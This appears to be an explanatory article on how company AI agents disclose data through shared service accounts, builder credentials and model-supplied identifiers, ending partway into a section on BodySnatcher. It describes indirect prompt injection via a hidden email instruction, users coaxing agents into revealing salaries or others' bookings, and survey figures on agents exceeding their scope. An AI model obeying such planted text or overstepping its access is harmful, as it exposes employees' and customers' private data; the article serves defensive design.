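# How company AI agents disclose data to the wrong people: service accounts, combined permissions and access rules written in prompts

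## What happens when an agent reads company data for someone?

A company AI agent is software that uses the company's records, such as email, files, customer accounts and databases, to answer questions and carry out tasks for employees or customers. It is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request, which ordinary software carries out, returning the result to the model as more text. Most employees are allowed to see only some of a company's records, and customers fewer still, but one agent often serves all of them. The system therefore has to establish whose permissions apply at some point between the question and the answer. The *deployer*, the organisation that configures the agent and puts it into use, decides where that happens, even if only by accepting a default.

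Take a company with four documents and three employees.

| Document | Ana, analyst | Hugo, HR director | Omar, head of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Handbook | may read | may read | may read |
| 2. Sales pipeline | may read | no access | may read |
| 3. Salary table | no access | may read | no access |
| 4. Restructuring plan | no access | may read | may read |

Ana asks the company agent what Omar earns. The answer is one row of document 3, so under the company's rules she should not get it. Omar should not get it from the agent either, although the row is about him, because the rule covers the whole document. Finer rules are possible. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a salary file from which a company might want to show some reader only the salaries below $15,000, or only the averages. Such a rule needs a program between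 the reader and the file to do the filtering. An agent with access to the salary table is also between the reader and the data, whether or not anyone designed it to filter.

### Who may see what

When Ana signs in to the company's systems, they check that she is who she claims to be. This check is called *authentication*. *Authorization* then determines what she may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail differently. A data store can verify which agent sent a request and still have no way to check whether the agent may make that request for this person.

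A *principal* is a person, agent or service whose authority a system can check and record. Each document has an *access control list*, a record of which principals may read or change it. Hugo is the only person on the list for document 3. Larger companies usually assign permissions to roles, such as "HR director", rather than to named people, and then assign people to those roles. Hugo's successor can then read the salary table on her first day without anyone editing the table's list.

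A backup program has to read every file without an employee present, so administrators give it a *service account*, which belongs to software rather than a person and has its own permissions. Programs and people usually prove their authority with an *access token*, a string of characters that an authorization server issues and that the program attaches to its requests. A token carries *scopes*, which are broad permissions such as "read files". Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which give anyone who presents them the access they carry. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor holds. When an agent requests data for Ana, the visitor is a program with a token rather than Ana herself.

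### From the question to the answer

Ana types her question. The agent's software places it in the model's *context*, the text that the model works from, along with the deployer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and anything the agent has kept from earlier conversations. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe what follows as a loop. At each step *t* the model *f* picks an action

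$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where *p* is the user's prompt, Tr is the record of all earlier actions and of what came back from each, and *M* is the agent's memory, which includes the deployer's instructions. The action is either a message to the user or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The "~" means that the action is a random draw from a probability distribution, so the same question can lead to different actions on different occasions.

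The inputs to *f* include permissions only if someone writes them into the prompt as text. Siu and colleagues keep permissions in a separate graph that records who may access what. In that graph, Ana has links to documents 1 and 2. The agent has its own links, which mathematically do not have to match hers.

To answer Ana's question, the model might call a tool named "search_documents" with the argument "Omar salary". In many agents, though, the software runs a search before the model chooses anything. It searches an index of the company's documents for passages close in meaning to the question and copies the best matches into the context. Engineers call this *retrieval*. Because the search program selects passages by relevance, its best match for a question about Omar's pay is the row that Ana isn't allowed to read.

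Tool calls increasingly travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data sources and tools. It separates the *host*, the application Ana talks to, from *servers*, each of which offers a few tools. Inside the host, a component called a client handles the connection to each server. Under the design principles on the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, the full conversation stays with the host and a server receives only the information it needs. This helps protect privacy, but it also means that a server cannot use the conversation to identify who is asking. A sample request on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page contains only a tool name ("get_weather"), one argument ("New York") and some technical data about the client software. To identify Ana as the person the call is for, the server has to rely on the access token.

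The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification requires a client that uses tokens to attach one to every HTTP request. The server answers with error 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and should answer with error 403 if the token is valid but its scopes are too narrow. Authorization is optional in the protocol, however, and servers that run on the same machine as the client and exchange text with it directly should take their credentials from that machine's environment instead. These servers use whatever credentials the person who set them up left there. Even with a valid token, a scope such as "files:read" permits reading files but does not distinguish document 2 from document 3. Deciding which of them a request may read still requires looking up a principal in the access control list.

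The server that offers the search tool often does not store the documents itself, so it has to request them from another system. MCP servers must accept only tokens issued specifically for them. A document store that follows the same rule will reject the token that Ana's client sent to the tool server, so the tool server has to present a different credential. If that credential represents Ana, the document store checks the access list for document 3, does not find her and refuses the request. If it belongs to a service account that may read all four documents, the same check correctly passes and the store returns the row. Companies use both designs, and mixtures of them.

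If the row comes back, the host adds it to the context and the model writes a sentence with Omar's salary in it. The access control list of document 3 doesn't apply to that sentence. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over information after its release "putting strings on information", and found that few systems attempted it and that those were incomplete. One of them, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and labelled the output with the highest level among them. An agent that did the same would mark its answer to Ana as salary data before anyone saw it.

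Finally, the answer reaches its *audience*, which is everyone who can read it, including people who did not ask. If Ana asked in a private chat, the audience is Ana. But suppose Hugo asks the agent the same question in a channel he shares with thirty colleagues. He is entitled to the figure and the document store correctly releases it to him, but the disclosure is still wrong because his colleagues are not entitled to it.

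When Ana opens the sales pipeline from her own file browser, she requests the file, chooses the action, holds the credential and reads the result. Access control in most companies developed around this kind of use. With an agent, these can be four different parties: Ana makes the request, the model or search program chooses the action, a service account holds the credential, and everyone in a channel reads the result. Surapani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the requester, the chooser and the credential holder, and add the service that receives the request as another party.

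### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which matter most here. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

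Under least privilege, what an agent may read depends on how its job is defined. An agent that serves the whole company needs all four documents, because Hugo and Omar between them may ask about any of them, but answering Ana's question takes at most documents 1 and 2. A deployer who defines the job that broadly can therefore give the agent access to everything and sincerely believe that this is the minimum.

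Saltzer and Schroeder noted that complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. A document store that checks each request from a service account against its lists does check every access, but it identifies the source as the service account, not Ana. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. A search index that copies each document's access list overnight has this problem. If Omar loses access to the restructuring plan at noon, the index will still treat him as entitled to it until the next copy. The same problem arises when an agent's tools keep something open between calls, such as a shopping basket with an identifying number that the model passes from one call to the next. The MCP tools page advises servers to treat the number only as a name and to check the caller's authorization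 every time it is used.

Two of the other principles also apply to agents. *Fail-safe defaults* means denying access unless a rule permits it. Mistakes are then easier to notice, because they usually lock out someone who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. *Least common mechanism* means minimizing the parts of a system that all users share, since anything shared is a possible path for information from one user to another. A single agent for the whole company conflicts with this principle because every user shares it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, so a violation is a reason to review the design carefully but doesn't prove that it is unsafe.

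### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happens when a program with its own authority acts for someone else. Its example, which Hardy called "a nearly true story", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the administrators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

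The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none of them satisfactory. One was to block the compiler from writing in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. Another was to block the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the administrators added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. A *confused deputy* is a program that has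 more authority than the person asking and mistakenly uses that authority for them.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a customer without a capability for BILL cannot give the compiler BILL as its output file. Hardy worked for a company that built an operating system on capabilities, so he was not neutral about the solution, but his explanation of the problem does not depend on capabilities being the right one.

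Ana's question is like the customer's file name, in that a program with wider access than the user acts on it. The agent's case is harder to notice, because Tymshare found out after losing its billing records, whereas the salary table is unchanged after Ana has read from it.

### Three kinds of threat

Ana may not be looking for confidential data. She might ask why the sales department's costs went up and get an answer that includes individual salaries. A safeguard that works 99 times in 100 prevents nearly all of the harm from users like her, who come across such data by accident.

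It does much less against an *adversarial user*, a logged-in user who deliberately seeks data they are not entitled to. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared system was that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user". Such a user can keep trying by rephrasing the question, claiming to be Hugo, or asking for the average salary of a team of one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Asking for human approval does not help either. The MCP tools page recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but when Ana is chatting with the agent, she gets the confirmation prompt herself.

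An outsider without an account cannot ask the agent anything, but can plant text where the agent will read it. Suppose a supplier sends Omar an email with an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the agent to look up the restructuring plan and send it to the supplier's address. When Omar asks the agent to summarise his inbox, the email enters the context as text, just as his request did, and the model may follow the hidden instruction as though Omar had written it. In *indirect prompt injection*, the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Siu and colleagues define it by two conditions: the instruction comes from an unauthorized source, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An instruction in a document does not meet these conditions by itself, since Omar may keep a to-do list there and want the agent to work through it.

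Omar is honest and is allowed to read document 4, so an access check will pass, but the plan can still end up with the supplier. Insiders can also plant text. Ana cannot read the salary table, but she can email Hugo, and if Hugo's agent follows the instructions in her email, it does so with Hugo's access.

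## Whose credentials do companies give their agents?

Whether Ana gets the row with Omar's salary depends largely on which credential the agent was set up to use for the document store. Four designs are common. An agent can share a service account with other agents and applications. It can use the credentials of the employee who built it. With *delegated access*, which vendors often call "on behalf of" access, it uses the requesting user's permissions. Or it can have a separate identity, meaning a service account of its own. Many companies use more than one of these designs, sometimes within a single agent.

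The setting narrows the choice. The table gives the usual arrangement in six kinds of deployment, although individual products differ.

| Deployment | Whose credential reaches the data | Where copies or indexes sit | Who reads the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace search assistant | Usually the asking employee's. The program that fills the index often has its own, much wider account | A search index, often at the assistant's vendor | The employee who asked |
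| Agent that a department builds on a low-code platform | The builder's or the user's, depending on a setting | Files that the builder uploaded to the platform | Everyone with whom the builder shares the agent |
| Customer support agent | A company account | Help articles and past support cases, in the support system | The customer, and staff who take over the conversation |
| Bot in a shared channel | The bot's own, or that of the person who connected it | The channel's message history | Every member of the channel, often including people who join later |
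| Agent connected to a database | The user's own database credential or a shared account | Query results in the conversation | The person who asked, and anyone who receives the resulting report |
| Scheduled agent | A stored credential, because nobody is signed in | Saved reports and logs | Everyone on the distribution list |

Companies have the fewest choices of credentials for agents in customer support. A customer who signs in to a shop's website normally has no account in the shop's internal customer database, so she has no permissions there for the agent to use. The agent has to use one of the company's accounts, and some other part of the system has to limit each lookup to the signed-in customer.

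### Delegated access, and how far it reaches

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, uses delegated access. Microsoft states that it reads emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data, and reaches only what the individual user may access. According to an older Microsoft page, Copilot can use a document in its answers to a user if that user has permission to view it. Both statements are Microsoft's descriptions of its own product, not independent test results.

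Letting an assistant use each employee's existing permissions appeals to deployers because the company has already decided who may read what, so nobody has to configure the assistant when an employee changes roles. Any mistakes in those permissions will also apply to the assistant.

However, delegated access can stop partway to the data. Alation sells software for cataloguing a company's data and building agents that query it. According to Alation's *Identity and permissions*, what a user gets from an agent depends on how the request was authenticated, the role and grants attached to that login, and the credential used to run the query in the warehouse (the database where a company keeps its records for analysis).

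Suppose Ana and Hugo ask the same Alation agent for average pay by department. If they each sign in personally, their requests carry their own identities, and the catalogue applies each person's role and grants. If the salary data is restricted and Ana has no grant, Alation returns error 404, "not found", instead of 403, "forbidden", so she doesn't learn that the data exists. If a program logs in with its own credentials, the request runs with the role the company assigned to that program, and everyone who reads the program's output gets the same data.

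The warehouse then separately authenticates a stored credential, either Ana's own or a shared service account's, and never receives her Alation token. If the credential is Ana's, the warehouse applies her row and column restrictions. If it belongs to the shared account, the warehouse applies that account's permissions, so Ana and Hugo can get the same rows if the catalogue lets them both use the data, even though each signed in personally. The warehouse logs both queries under the service account, although Alation keeps its own record of who started them.

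Alation sensibly defaults to the user's own credential and uses the shared account only if an administrator has enabled it for that data and someone has selected it. But a deployer who checks only that users sign in as themselves would miss the setting that determines which rows they get.

### The builder's own account

Low-code platforms let employees assemble an agent from ready-made parts. Suppose Omar uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code platform, to build an agent that answers questions about sales. When he connects it to the customer database, he can require each user to sign in, or he can supply his own credentials, which Microsoft calls "maker-provided". If he supplies his own, the agent uses them no matter who is chatting with it. Microsoft warns that this could expose data or capabilities too widely.

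Builders can still have a good reason to choose maker-provided credentials. In January, on a Microsoft support forum, Duffy (2026) described an agent meant to answer colleagues' questions with data from ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Duffy had read-only access to ServiceNow, thought this was enough, and wanted the agent to use it instead of each colleague's own access. Switching the tool to maker-provided credentials worked. If every colleague may see the data anyway, this saves the company from setting up an account for each of them.

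An older version of Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication* recommended using the agent author's credentials for low-risk tasks, such as finding the support team's phone number for a zip code. But the same setting works equally well for a salary database, and the person judging the risk is the agent's author, who may know little about access control.

It is less clear whose credentials an agent uses if the builder leaves the setting alone. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, said in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials by default. Duffy had to change a setting to get that behaviour, so the default has probably varied with the type of tool or the version. Administrators can now overrule builders. A Microsoft notice republished by itelio gave 25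 August 2026 as the scheduled date for a control that permits only end-user credentials. The control is off by default.

Other platforms have the same problem. Nudge Security, which monitors the AI tools its customers use, found agents on 15 platforms, including Atlassian's Rovo and Zapier. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), some of these platforms give an agent a dedicated account, but often the agent runs on its creator's API key (a secret string that identifies an account to a program) or OAuth grant. OAuth is the standard behind the "allow" buttons that let one program use a person's data in another. Nudge pointed out that when an agent uses its creator's credentials, the company's logs show the employee and not the agent, and the agent's access may stay the same after the employee changes roles. If Omar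 moves from sales to procurement, his old agent may keep reading the sales pipeline.

### Agents that run with nobody signed in

An agent that compiles a sales summary at six every Monday morning runs with no user present to log in. Other agents start when a chosen event occurs. In Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the event sends the agent data about what happened, and the agent then acts without waiting for a person.

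A practitioner's guide, *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, says to always use maker-provided credentials for autonomous agents, because there is no user session to take other credentials from. It recommends treating these credentials like service accounts, giving them minimal privileges and regularly replacing passwords and keys. The guide limits this advice to well-defined actions that are not sensitive, and its example is an agent that answers holiday-planning questions by email.

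An agent can use delegated access even when no user is present, because a person can give permission in advance and the platform can store it. According to another notice on itelio, Microsoft scheduled a public preview for 30 July 2026 of background triggers that run with the credentials of the end user with whom the builder has shared the agent. A summary for Ana could then be limited to what she is allowed to read.

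Help Net Security reported from Nudge's data that OAuth grants to AI tools remain valid until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The tokens issued under these grants can also work for someone who steals them. In 2025, attackers stole tokens that customers had deliberately granted to the AI chat tool Drift and used them to copy data from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies.

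Security specialists call permissions that are always active "standing access". In March, Delinea (2026) found that 59% of more than 2,000 surveyed IT decision-makers, all at companies using or piloting AI, had no viable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other software accounts. Delinea sells such an alternative, so it had an interest in the result, but the finding is consistent with the problem of the Monday-morning agent.

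### One account for everything, or one for each agent

A shared service account is often the quickest way to get an agent working, because the team needs only one account and one stored credential. It also works with older systems that cannot accept a token on a user's behalf, and it keeps the search index simple. A single index of all the documents at Ana's company holds four documents. Separate indexes for Ana, Hugo and Omar would hold eight in total, and in a company of ten thousand people they would include ten thousand copies of the handbook. A single index can still enforce individual permissions, but only if someone builds and maintains a filter for each query.

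A survey in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives some idea of the work that a team saves by using a shared account. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, asked 228 IT and security professionals how long it takes to implement and maintain authentication for a typical agent. Of these, 17% said less than a day, 23% one to three days, 20% four to ten days and 7% longer, while the remaining third were unsure. Baron suggests that shared accounts may become "pragmatic shortcuts" when this takes several days. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask respondents why they used them.

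In a post on its security blog, Microsoft argues for giving each agent a separate identity with a named owner, a stated purpose and narrow roles. If the agent misbehaves, its owner can then disable it without stopping anything else, and its actions can be identified in the logs. The post also explains why teams grant broader roles instead. A team gives its agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the agent only has to read. Later the agent has to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds write access, again more than the job needs. Other teams grant an administrator role to get a pilot running and never reduce it.

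A separate identity shows which agent read the salary table, but it does not apply Ana's permissions to what the agent reads. The design therefore works best when all of an agent's users are allowed to see the same things. For example, a handbook agent that can read only document 1 cannot disclose anything else. When users have different permissions, the deployer has to combine the agent's identity with the user's, and Microsoft says that teams consistently fail to establish which of the two their agent is using.

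### How common is each design?

Writers on agent security often repeat that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for their agents. HackerNoob.tips, for instance, attributes the number to "recent industry surveys" and describes these organisations as using one long-lived account in place of separate credentials for each agent. The figure almost certainly comes from Baron's survey, which does not support that description. (Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance contains an unrelated 43%, the share of organisations where more than half of employees regularly use agents.)

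Baron asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. The percentages add up to 174, so many respondents must have chosen more than one answer. A company with one old shared account and twenty agents that have their own identities could count towards the 43%. Baron also asked how an agent's access is typically determined, and only 11% named a shared or generic account.

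Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of chief information security officers, found that 21% of organisations use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions for agents. On 29 September, Delinea (2026) published a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. According to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, about half of these organisations let an agent act with the rights of the person who launched it.

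| Authority the agent uses | How its identity appears (Baron) | How its access is determined (Baron) | Other surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or generic account | 43% | 11% | 21% (Okta) |
| A human user's | 31% | 23% | About 50% (Delinea, in Clubic) |
| The agent's own | 36% | 18% | |
| Application or workload identity | 52% | | |
| Predefined rules or automation | | 25% | |
| Unsure | 12% | 16% | |

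All three sponsors sell identity or access products. Aembit, which paid for Baron's survey and helped write the questions, sells identity management for agents. Baron's respondents volunteered for an online survey about agent security, so they are probably not a random sample of companies. Even with a random sample, the 43% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

A more basic problem is that these surveys do not measure how many companies are exposed to a question like Ana's. A "shared" account in the surveys may be one that several agents share. The exposure depends on whether several *users* share the agent's authority, which can also happen with an application identity or an agent's own dedicated account. The percentage of companies where this happens could easily be higher than 43%.

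### How many companies use agents?

Most estimates of the share of companies using agents are around 80%. SailPoint, another identity vendor, found in 2025 that 82% of companies used applications with agents. It later found that 79% had agents in production, according to Help Net Security's *In 2027, "the agent did it" stops being an excuse* (2026). In Baron's survey, 18% of respondents reported no use of agents, but only 15% said agents were not in use in their production environments. Everyone in the first group should also have been in the second, so some respondents either answered inconsistently or skipped a question.

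The highest figure, 95%, comes from a ConductorOne (2026) survey of 508 IT and security leaders at US organisations with more than 1,000 employees. ConductorOne also sells identity software. The figure refers to agents that autonomously perform IT or security tasks. When the same respondents described their organisations' progress with agents, 31% said they already operated with software agents working alongside people, and another 32% reported early agent workflows in production, for a total of 63%. The gap between 63% and 95% most likely reflects differences in what people count as an agent, since companies have run automated IT scripts for decades.

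Nudge's data comes from software that monitors which tools are connected, so it doesn't rely on anyone's recollection. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own way of setting permissions. The figures cover only Nudge's customers and the agents its software can detect.

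### Policies and the checks behind them

In Delinea's September survey, 99.7% of organisations had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access. Only 51% checked access against the policy in real time, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. In the rest, a rule that bars the sales agent from the salary table may not be enforced when the agent requests the data.

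Agents can also keep their access after a task ends. In 42% of organisations, nothing automatically removed an agent's access when its session ended. Some revoke permissions on a schedule or wait for an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Even after revoking a credential, some organisations need more time to end a session that is already running.

Delinea also surveyed 2,250 employees outside IT, and 76% said they had at some point bypassed the required approval for using AI. Clubic reports that 34% of the IT respondents said the most recent grant of access to an AI tool had come from a business team without oversight or from an employee without formal approval. When an IT department reports whose credentials its company's agents use, it may therefore be leaving out many of those agents.

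SailPoint's figures on controls are bleaker and harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that, in SailPoint's research, 2% of enterprises have identity security controls designed for agents, but 24% "govern agentic security". Both figures could be right if the 24% includes enterprises that use ordinary controls. SailPoint uses the 2% figure to describe a "40:1" gap between adoption and security.

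### Agents that reached the wrong data

SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) is the source of a frequently quoted claim that agents at 80% of companies have performed unintended actions. The research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees and paid them a token sum. It asked which actions their agents had performed beyond the intended scope:

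| Action | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems | 39% |
| Accessed inappropriate data | 33% |
| Allowed inappropriate data to be downloaded | 32% |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31% |
| Used the internet | 26% |
| Revealed access credentials | 23% |
| Ordered something | 16% |

The 80% is everyone who did not answer "never", so it includes companies whose agent did nothing worse than look something up online. SailPoint's key findings nevertheless describe it as the share of companies whose agents accessed and shared inappropriate data. The 31% is the relevant number for disclosure to the wrong people, but it counts an answer to a curious colleague the same as a leak to a competitor.

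Later surveys report higher figures. Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) gives 67%, from 400 IT and security leaders in the US and UK, and Delinea's September survey gives 87%. These figures and the earlier 33% can't be read as a trend, because the questions differ. Akeyless, which sells identity security, counted suspicions. Delinea counted both confirmed and suspected cases. According to Clubic, about three quarters of the 87% were confirmed, or roughly 65% overall. Delinea's criterion was access to sensitive data beyond the agent's intended scope. This would include a case where Hugo asks for the holiday calendar and his agent also opens the salary table, even if Hugo is allowed to read both and nobody else sees either.

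These answers also depend on what companies can detect. Only 52% of SailPoint's respondents could track and audit all the data that their agents used or shared. In Delinea's survey, fewer than one in five had detected their most recent case as it happened, and 55% took at least a day. A company with poor logs may report no incidents because it missed them, and so look safer than a careful company that found several. The true rate could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

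Neither Baron nor SailPoint breaks incidents down by credential design, so their surveys don't show whether a shared account leaks more than delegated access does, or by how much. A useful measurement would start from a known number of requests, check each answer against the permissions of everyone who could read it, and compare agents that use different credentials.

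## Why can a shared service account show one user another user's data?

Suppose Ana's company gives its agent a service account that may read all four documents. Ana signs in to the chat application, which establishes who she is, and asks what Omar earns. The model calls the search tool with the argument "Omar salary". The tool server confirms that the call comes from the company's agent and passes the query to the document store with the service account's token. The store finds that account on the list for document 3 and returns Omar's row, which the model includes in its answer to Ana.

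Every check in this sequence gave the correct result, but no component compared Ana with the access list for the salary table. The chat application identified her but had no access list to check, and the document store, which holds the list, received a request that named only the service account. Everyone who can use the agent, including Ana and Omar, can therefore see the salary table. Oracle says in a blog post about connecting agents to its databases that if every request arrives through one privileged account, the database cannot determine which signed-in user sent it, and that account becomes the security boundary.

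### The confused deputy condition

Siu and colleagues give a formal condition for this failure, based on their graph of who may access what. Let *R* be the set of permissions in the graph, so that (Ana, document 1) belongs to *R* and (Ana, document 3) does not. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent's action accesses a target for which

$$(s_{\mathrm{user}}, s_{\mathrm{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\mathrm{agent}}, s_{\mathrm{target}}) \in R$$

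An agent can show a user data they shouldn't see when it opens a resource that its service account has permission to access but the user does not. If the service account also lacked permission, the data store would refuse the request. If the model answered without opening the salary table, it would have no salary to disclose.

Whether the agent performs the access depends on the model. The permissions do not, so a deployer can compare them before anyone asks a question. If *P(x)* is the set of documents that *x* may read, the documents at risk for a user *u* are those that the agent's account may read and the user may not:

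$$\mathrm{Exposed}(u) = P(\mathrm{agent}) \setminus P(u)$$

For the four documents at Ana's company, this gives:

| Account the agent uses | Exposed to Ana | Exposed to Hugo | Exposed to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account for all four documents | 3 and 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Omar's own account | 4 | 2 | none |
| Service account for the handbook only | none | none | none |

With the widest account, even the HR director gains something, because Hugo has no access to the sales pipeline.

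Siu and colleagues classify the confused deputy as a failure of "source authorization", their requirement that an agent follow instructions only from authorized sources. But their formal test for this requirement checks only whether the source is authenticated or, if it is not, whether the action serves the user's task. Ana passes because she is signed in. Another of their requirements, "data isolation", does catch her question, because it checks whether each piece of information may flow from its source to its destination, and a figure from document 3 may not flow to Ana. A filter for suspicious instructions would be of little use here, because Ana's instruction is not suspicious and Hugo might type the same words.

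### Why demonstrations and tests miss it

Three people and four documents make twelve combinations, of which the company's rules permit eight. A demonstration normally uses permitted combinations, such as Hugo asking about a salary, Omar asking about the pipeline, or Ana asking how many days of holiday she has. An agent using the service account that can read everything can answer all eight correctly, as would an agent with delegated access. The two designs differ only on the four forbidden combinations, which someone demonstrating an agent's usefulness has no reason to try.

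Functional tests often have the same gap because they check whether the agent finds the right document and reports it accurately. A tester who signs in as Ana and asks about Omar's pay will get an accurate figure and may record a success.

Oracle's post describes a more informative test, using expense claims. Two people sign in and send the same prompt. The agent calls the same tool and runs the same database query for both, but each person gets only the results they are authorized to see. With a shared account and no other filter, both would get the same rows. The test takes little effort, but the team needs a second test user with narrower permissions and a written list of what that user should not get.

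For the same reason, an adversarial user doesn't need a software exploit or a stolen password. Ana can just ask the agent for the data, because the agent, the tool server and the document store are all working as the deployer configured them. A scan for known software vulnerabilities would find nothing to patch.

### The builder's permissions

In the second row of the table, Omar builds an agent on a low-code platform and connects it with his own credentials. Everyone who uses the agent gets Omar's permissions, so Ana can ask for the restructuring plan and get it through his account. Microsoft (2026) lists this setup among ten misconfigurations it sees in real deployments of agents.

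Omar cannot find this problem by testing the agent himself, because it uses his credentials and so can only show him documents he already has access to. The problem first appears when he shares the agent with someone else. According to Microsoft, builders often let an agent use their own credentials for convenience during development or testing, and the agent keeps using them after publication.

The post also helps explain the conflicting descriptions of whose credentials Copilot Studio uses by default. It states that tools use the end user's credentials by default, but also that "certain tools" default to the builder's. The default therefore seems to depend on the tool, so a builder has to check each one.

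The risk is greater if Omar forgets that the agent exists. Microsoft warns that a published agent can still be called even if nobody has used it for weeks, and that a dormant action with the builder's credentials can still carry out privileged operations.

Administrators can forbid agents from using their builders' credentials, but Microsoft's documentation warns that the change immediately affects every existing agent in the *environment*, the administrative unit the setting applies to. Users then have to sign in to each connected service themselves, and scheduled agents fail. A company that still needs some agents to run on their builders' credentials could keep them in a separate environment.

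### A customer number that the model fills in

Suppose a customer support agent works through a company account and has a tool that looks up orders by customer number. The application writes into the prompt that the signed-in customer is number 4417. When she asks where her parcel is, the model copies 4417 into the tool call and gets her orders. This works in testing because each test customer asks only about their own parcel.

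Then a customer writes that she is asking for her husband, whose number is 4418. The model may well put 4418 in the call. The database receives a valid query from an account that is allowed to read all orders, so it returns the orders of whoever has that number, whether or not that is her husband. A Microsoft developer blog post (2024) explains that the model effectively generates the inputs to the systems behind it, and that what the user types can change those inputs in ways the developer did not intend. The customer's sign-in was genuine, but the system passed her identity to the database only as a number that the model could replace.

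*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an AI travel agent that researchers at the security company Tenable built to test this kind of risk. Customers could use it to book trips and look up or change their reservations. The researchers connected it to a file of invented customers and card details in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service, and gave it restrictive instructions. They also chose the action "get item", which returns one reservation for a given reservation number, over "get items", because they wanted users to see only one reservation at a time.

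When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran "get item" three times and returned all three, including the customers' card details. They had picked the numbers at random and described the request as a straightforward prompt. The tool returned only one item per call, but nothing limited which items it could fetch or how many times the agent could call it. Tenable built the agent itself and filled it with dummy data, so no real customer's data leaked. The test therefore shows that the design can fail, but not how often companies build agents this way.

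The system was wrongly designed to treat the reservation number as both the name of a record and permission to read it. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because a customer who could name the billing file could get the compiler to write to it. Web developers call a similar error an "insecure direct object reference", where changing a number in a web address brings up someone else's invoice.

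Tenable recommends splitting data stores by sensitivity, limiting what agents can update, and monitoring prompts and actions. Moving the card details elsewhere would reduce the damage, but one customer could still read another's travel plans. *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide for the popular agent-building toolkit LangChain, addresses the cause more directly. It warns that letting the model control the user ID may be a security risk, and tells developers to have the application set it. The model then chooses only the arguments that a user may legitimately influence, such as a date range. The application adds number 4417 from the sign-in, and nothing the customer types can change it.

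This alone would not be enough for the travel agent. A customer may have several bookings, so the model still has to supply a reservation number to identify the one she means. The tool also has to check that reservation 24 belongs to customer 4417 before returning it. Long random reservation numbers would be harder to guess, but they would not stop someone who had seen another customer's number on a printed itinerary.

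### BodySnatcher

An agent can use the requesting user's permissions at every step and still disclose data to the wrong person if the system misidentifies who is asking. This happened in ServiceNow, where employees can message the chatbot from other programs, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow must verify that each message comes from a genuine connection to one of those programs and identify the employee who wrote it. In the design at issue, the connection presents a stored secret, and a feature called auto-linking matches the sender to a ServiceNow account.

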